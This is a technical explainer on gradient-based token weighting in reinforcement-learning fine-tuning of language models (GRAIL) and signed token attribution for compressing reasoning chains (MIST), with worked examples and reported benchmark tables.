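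### GRAIL: stronger training for sensitive tokens

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the variant used here, a solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight solutions are right, each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25.

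Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token gets the same advantage, so filler words count as much as the decisive step. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) changes this by multiplying the advantage by a separate weight for each token.

1. Take the answer that the model gave, right or wrong, and compute its loss, which is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
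2. Compute the gradient gₜ of this loss with respect to the embedding eₜ of each token. The token's score is sₜ = ‖gₜ ⊙ eₜ‖₂, where ⊙ means multiplying the matching entries.
3. Take the logarithm of each score (plus a tiny constant), because a few scores are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest.
4. Subtract the mean of the solution's log-scores and divide by their standard deviation to get zₜ.
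5. Set the weight to 1 + 0.5zₜ, but never below 0.5 or above 5.

A token one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 1.5, and every token at least one standard deviation below the mean gets 0.5. Pala and colleagues override the formula for some tokens, giving the answer's own tokens the maximum weight of 5, and the markers around the answer and everything after it a weight of 1.

GRAIL takes the L2 norm of gₜ ⊙ eₜ, whereas gradient times input adds up its entries. For the gradient (3, −4) and the embedding (4, 3), the entries are 12 and −12, which add up to 0 but have a norm of about 17, so large effects don't cancel out in GRAIL's score. In the three-word sentiment model, GRAIL's scores are 3, 4 and 0 instead of three equal gradient norms.

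GRAIL's score also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the embedding space and the model's weights together leaves the outputs unchanged. One such rotation turns the gradient into (5, 0) and the embedding into (0, 5). Gradient times input is still 0, but GRAIL's score falls from 17 to 0.

The norm also discards the sign. Suppose one token's gradient entries are (3, 0) and another's are (−3, 0). One token pushed the model towards its answer and the other pushed it away, but both score 3 and get the same weight. If that weight is 1.5 and the advantage is −0.25, training makes both tokens less likely with the same strength, 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

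### What GRAIL gained

Pala and colleagues trained five models with three to eight billion parameters for 200 steps on mathematics problems, then tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 2.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO, depending on the model. Training took 49–60% longer for the four models they timed.

Some of the largest gains came on the 2024 AIME competition, a small test of 30 problems that each model tried three times. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 27.8% to 36.7%, or eight more right answers out of 90, which accounts for 1.5 points of its 3.7-point average gain.

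The published gains for the two Qwen3 models come from a version that weights tokens only in wrong solutions. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Solutions with token weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| Correct only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| Wrong only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
| All | 58.15 | 58.79 |

Weighting tokens in all solutions raised the larger model's score by only about one point. Pala and colleagues conclude that GRAIL is better at finding errors than at finding decisive correct steps. Average weights in the middle of the reasoning were higher in wrong solutions than in correct ones. They hypothesize that these higher weights mark where the logic failed, but they did not compare the weights with labelled errors.

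The higher weights could also come from text after the answer. Tokens there have almost no gradient, and their very low log-scores pull down the solution's mean. A solution with a lot of this text would therefore have higher weights throughout its reasoning.

Part of the gain may also come from penalizing wrong solutions more heavily overall, because their answer tokens get five times the usual weight. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that training on wrong solutions is surprisingly effective for generalization. Shuffling the weights among a solution's reasoning tokens would separate the two effects, but the experiments do not include this control.

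Some evidence suggests that the scores themselves matter. Taking the gradient at the second-to-last layer instead of at the embeddings lowered the smaller Qwen3 model's average from 58.15% to 53.41%, which is worse than GRPO.

### Does the training signal need the sign?

In theory, a token's credit should be signed. *OPPO* (2026) defines it as the model's chance of eventually answering correctly just after the token, minus that chance just before it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses the same quantity, which is positive exactly when the token makes a correct solution more likely.

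Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In one attempt, its first step raises the chance of success to 0.8, its second contains an error that lowers the chance to 0.2, and its wrong answer lowers it to 0. The ideal credits are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2. They add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the initial chance of success.

In a large group of solutions, GRPO would give all three steps about −0.5. GRAIL multiplies this by positive weights, so the good first step still gets a penalty. If the answer is especially sensitive to that step, the penalty is larger than under GRPO. GRAIL can therefore correct the size of the change in a token's probability, but not its direction.

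Restoring the sign of gradient times input would not produce the ideal credits either. The gradient describes the answer the model gave, so a token that made one wrong answer less likely may have made another more likely. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) presents a rival to GRAIL and acknowledges a similar limitation. Its scores measure shifts in the model's own answers, which may have little to do with whether the checker accepts those answers.

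The gradient also treats the rest of the chain as fixed. The method chosen in the first line may determine everything the model writes afterwards, and so its chance of success. But once the chain contains "so x = 12", a small change to the first line may hardly affect the answer.

An unreliable sign could also do more damage than a missing one. A weight with the wrong sign makes training reinforce a token that it should have discouraged, while a weight with only the wrong size still changes the token in the same direction as GRPO. This is a real risk, since gradient times input did worse with its sign than without it in Madsen and colleagues' masking test. GRAIL's results show that unsigned weights can improve training, but they don't include a signed version for comparison, so they don't show whether a reliable sign would improve it further.

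### Deleting reasoning tokens

The sign is more directly useful for shortening a reasoning chain. A token that made the correct answer less likely is a good candidate for deletion, but the gradient norm could rank it among the tokens to keep.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents MIST, a signed method that scores tokens by their hidden states and combines two measures.

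- Necessity is the fall in the correct answer's log-probability when a token's hidden state is set to zero.
- Sufficiency is the rise in that log-probability when the model runs without the chain and the token's hidden state replaces the one at the last position.

Measuring these effects exactly takes a separate run for every token, so MIST estimates them to first order at each layer:

necessity ≈ g · h

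sufficiency ≈ g′ · (h − h′)

Here h is the token's hidden state in the run with the chain, and g is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to h. In the run without the chain, h′ is the hidden state at the last position, and g′ is the gradient with respect to h′. The necessity estimate is therefore gradient times input, applied to hidden states. Scoring the whole chain takes two backward passes.

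MIST adds up each estimate over the layers, giving more weight to layers whose updates push towards the answer. It then standardises each measure within the chain and combines them, with 60% of the weight on necessity. The estimates keep their signs up to this point, and strongly negative tokens rank last. But standardising moves the zero point, so a negative final score means a token is below average, not necessarily that it pushed away from the answer.

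Zhao and colleagues checked the estimates against exact interventions on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one test, they shrank single hidden states in eight chains. Among the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median change in log-probability was within about 10% of the estimate. A second check compares the tokens that the estimates and the exact interventions rank highest. It is more useful because a median can hide the minority of cases where the output has saturated.

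| Measure | Agreement on the top 30% | Agreement on the top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sufficiency | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Chance | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The estimates are much better than chance, but more than a quarter of the tokens in their top 30% are not in the top 30% found by exact interventions. The exact interventions also change only one token at a time. If a chain says "4 × 30 = 120" and then "she spends $120", removing only one "120" may have little effect, as with the two mentions of Tuesday.

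### Compression results

To test MIST, Zhao and colleagues collected chains that led to correct answers, kept the top 50–100% of tokens in each, and fine-tuned the model on the results. They compared MIST with TokenSkip, which uses a separate model to score tokens, and with an L1 gradient norm. The table shows the change in accuracy and the reduction in generated text, as percentages relative to training on full chains.

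| Task and model | MIST: accuracy | MIST: less text | TokenSkip: accuracy | TokenSkip: less text | Norm: accuracy | Norm: less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | −2.4 | 21.3 | −4.3 | 20.0 | −11.9 | 8.9 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | −1.3 | 13.4 | −2.1 | 10.4 | −9.2 | 14.8 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 1.5B | +5.3 | 9.3 | −4.1 | 10.2 | −6.6 | 3.9 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | +1.2 | 10.6 | −2.3 | 13.8 | −3.8 | 7.2 |

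MIST had the best accuracy in all four settings. It also beat the gradient norm in three further settings with more general questions. Token savings were modest because the fine-tuned models shortened their reasoning less than the training chains had been shortened.

The comparison between MIST and the gradient norm does not isolate the effect of the sign, because MIST also multiplies by the hidden state, uses every layer and adds the sufficiency measure. The norm was computed only at the second-to-last layer, the worst of the four positions in GRAIL's experiment.

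This norm comes from *Adaptive GoGI-Skip* (Zhuang, 2025), a method that looks better in its own tests. Zhuang chose an earlier layer of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and kept more tokens where the model was uncertain about the next one. Text length on the GSM8K problems fell from 258 tokens to 113, while accuracy rose from 89.6% to 89.9%. With the norm alone and a fixed deletion rate, accuracy on the other three benchmarks was 1.1 to 1.3 points lower than with the full method. Zhuang warns that deleting tokens by gradient size alone can break the sequence of the reasoning.

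*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the sign, but without using gradients. It removes whole steps from a chain and fits a linear model to the changes in the log-probability of later steps. A positive coefficient means a step made a later one more likely. This captures effects that a flat gradient misses, but it needs about one forward pass per step. The basic version removes one step at a time, so it can still miss redundant steps. A second version also removes random pairs.

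### When the answer is almost certain

A long derivation often ends by stating the result, so the model only has to copy it into the answer. The answer's probability p can then be close to one, and the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient for every token in the chain. GRAIL and MIST both differentiate a log-probability, and this choice of output does not remove the factor.

For a one-token answer, GRAIL's normalisation removes the factor 1 − p. If every score in a solution is multiplied by 1 − p, every log-score changes by log(1 − p), and subtracting the mean cancels that change. The cancellation fails if the scores become as small as the constant that GRAIL adds before taking the logarithm, or if rounding has already corrupted the gradients. Pala and colleagues trained in bfloat16, which rounds any probability above about 0.998 to one, although software often computes the softmax more precisely.

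MIST standardises its two measures separately, which matters because they come from runs with different levels of confidence. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.999 with the chain and 0.1 without it. The factor is then 0.001 for necessity and 0.9 for sufficiency, so adding the raw scores would make the ranking depend almost entirely on sufficiency. Taking the sufficiency gradient in the run without the chain also keeps that gradient from shrinking when the chain makes the answer obvious. Zhuang's method is safe because it compares each token's score with a percentile of the scores in the same chain.

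These steps do not fully solve the problem when the answer has several tokens. The loss adds up the tokens' log-probabilities, and the gradient of each is scaled by its own factor. Suppose a model writes "42" as two tokens, with a probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.999 for "2". The factors are 0.4 and 0.001, so a reasoning token that mattered only for the "2" has its gradient shrunk 400 times as much as one that mattered only for the "4". Normalising within the chain cannot undo this, because the chain's tokens no longer share one factor. Using the log-odds of each answer token would remove the imbalance.

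Scores are also unreliable for comparing chains. Raw scores can differ because one answer was more certain than another. *GMTS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training gradients, which tend to be larger for tokens that are harder to predict. Standardising the scores within each chain avoids this problem but gives every chain the same spread of scores, whether its tokens mattered a great deal or hardly at all. A GRAIL weight of 1.5 therefore shows that a token stands out within its own chain, but tokens with the same weight in different chains may not have mattered equally.

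### An early comparison with and without reasoning

*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared raw scores in this way. The researchers gave GPT-J 50 questions from each of four data sets. One prompt asked for the answer directly, and another contained examples that led the model to write out its reasoning first. They marked the relevant words in each question and scored them with the L1 gradient norm and gradient times input, each in a plain and a contrastive version.

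Written reasoning lowered the average size of the scores for every data set and method. Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores were diluted because the model spread its attention over more tokens.

A change in confidence could produce the same result. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.6 without reasoning and 0.99 with it. The factor 1 − p falls from 0.4 to 0.01, so the log-probability gradients would be 40 times smaller even if the question affected the log-odds just as much.

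The softmax factor cannot explain the lower scores if the researchers differentiated logits, because those gradients lack that factor. Their introduction names the logit of the next token, but the formulas in their appendix use a general function f. They took their four methods from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, which also gives the logit as its example. A change shared by all logits is also unlikely to explain the lower scores, because the contrastive scores fell too. The logits could still have flattened for other reasons.

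Another possible cause is that the gradient is computed with the written reasoning held fixed. If the question is how much 4 items cost at $30 each and the chain contains "4 × 30 = 120", the model can copy the answer from the chain. Changing the 4 in the question would have led the model to write a different chain, but the gradient doesn't include that effect. The question's score can therefore fall even if the question matters as much as before.

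Wu and colleagues also found that scores usually varied less between rewordings of a question when the model wrote out its reasoning. But if all the scores are ten times smaller, their differences are ten times smaller too. To show that the model responds more consistently, one would have to compare the variation with the average score in each condition.
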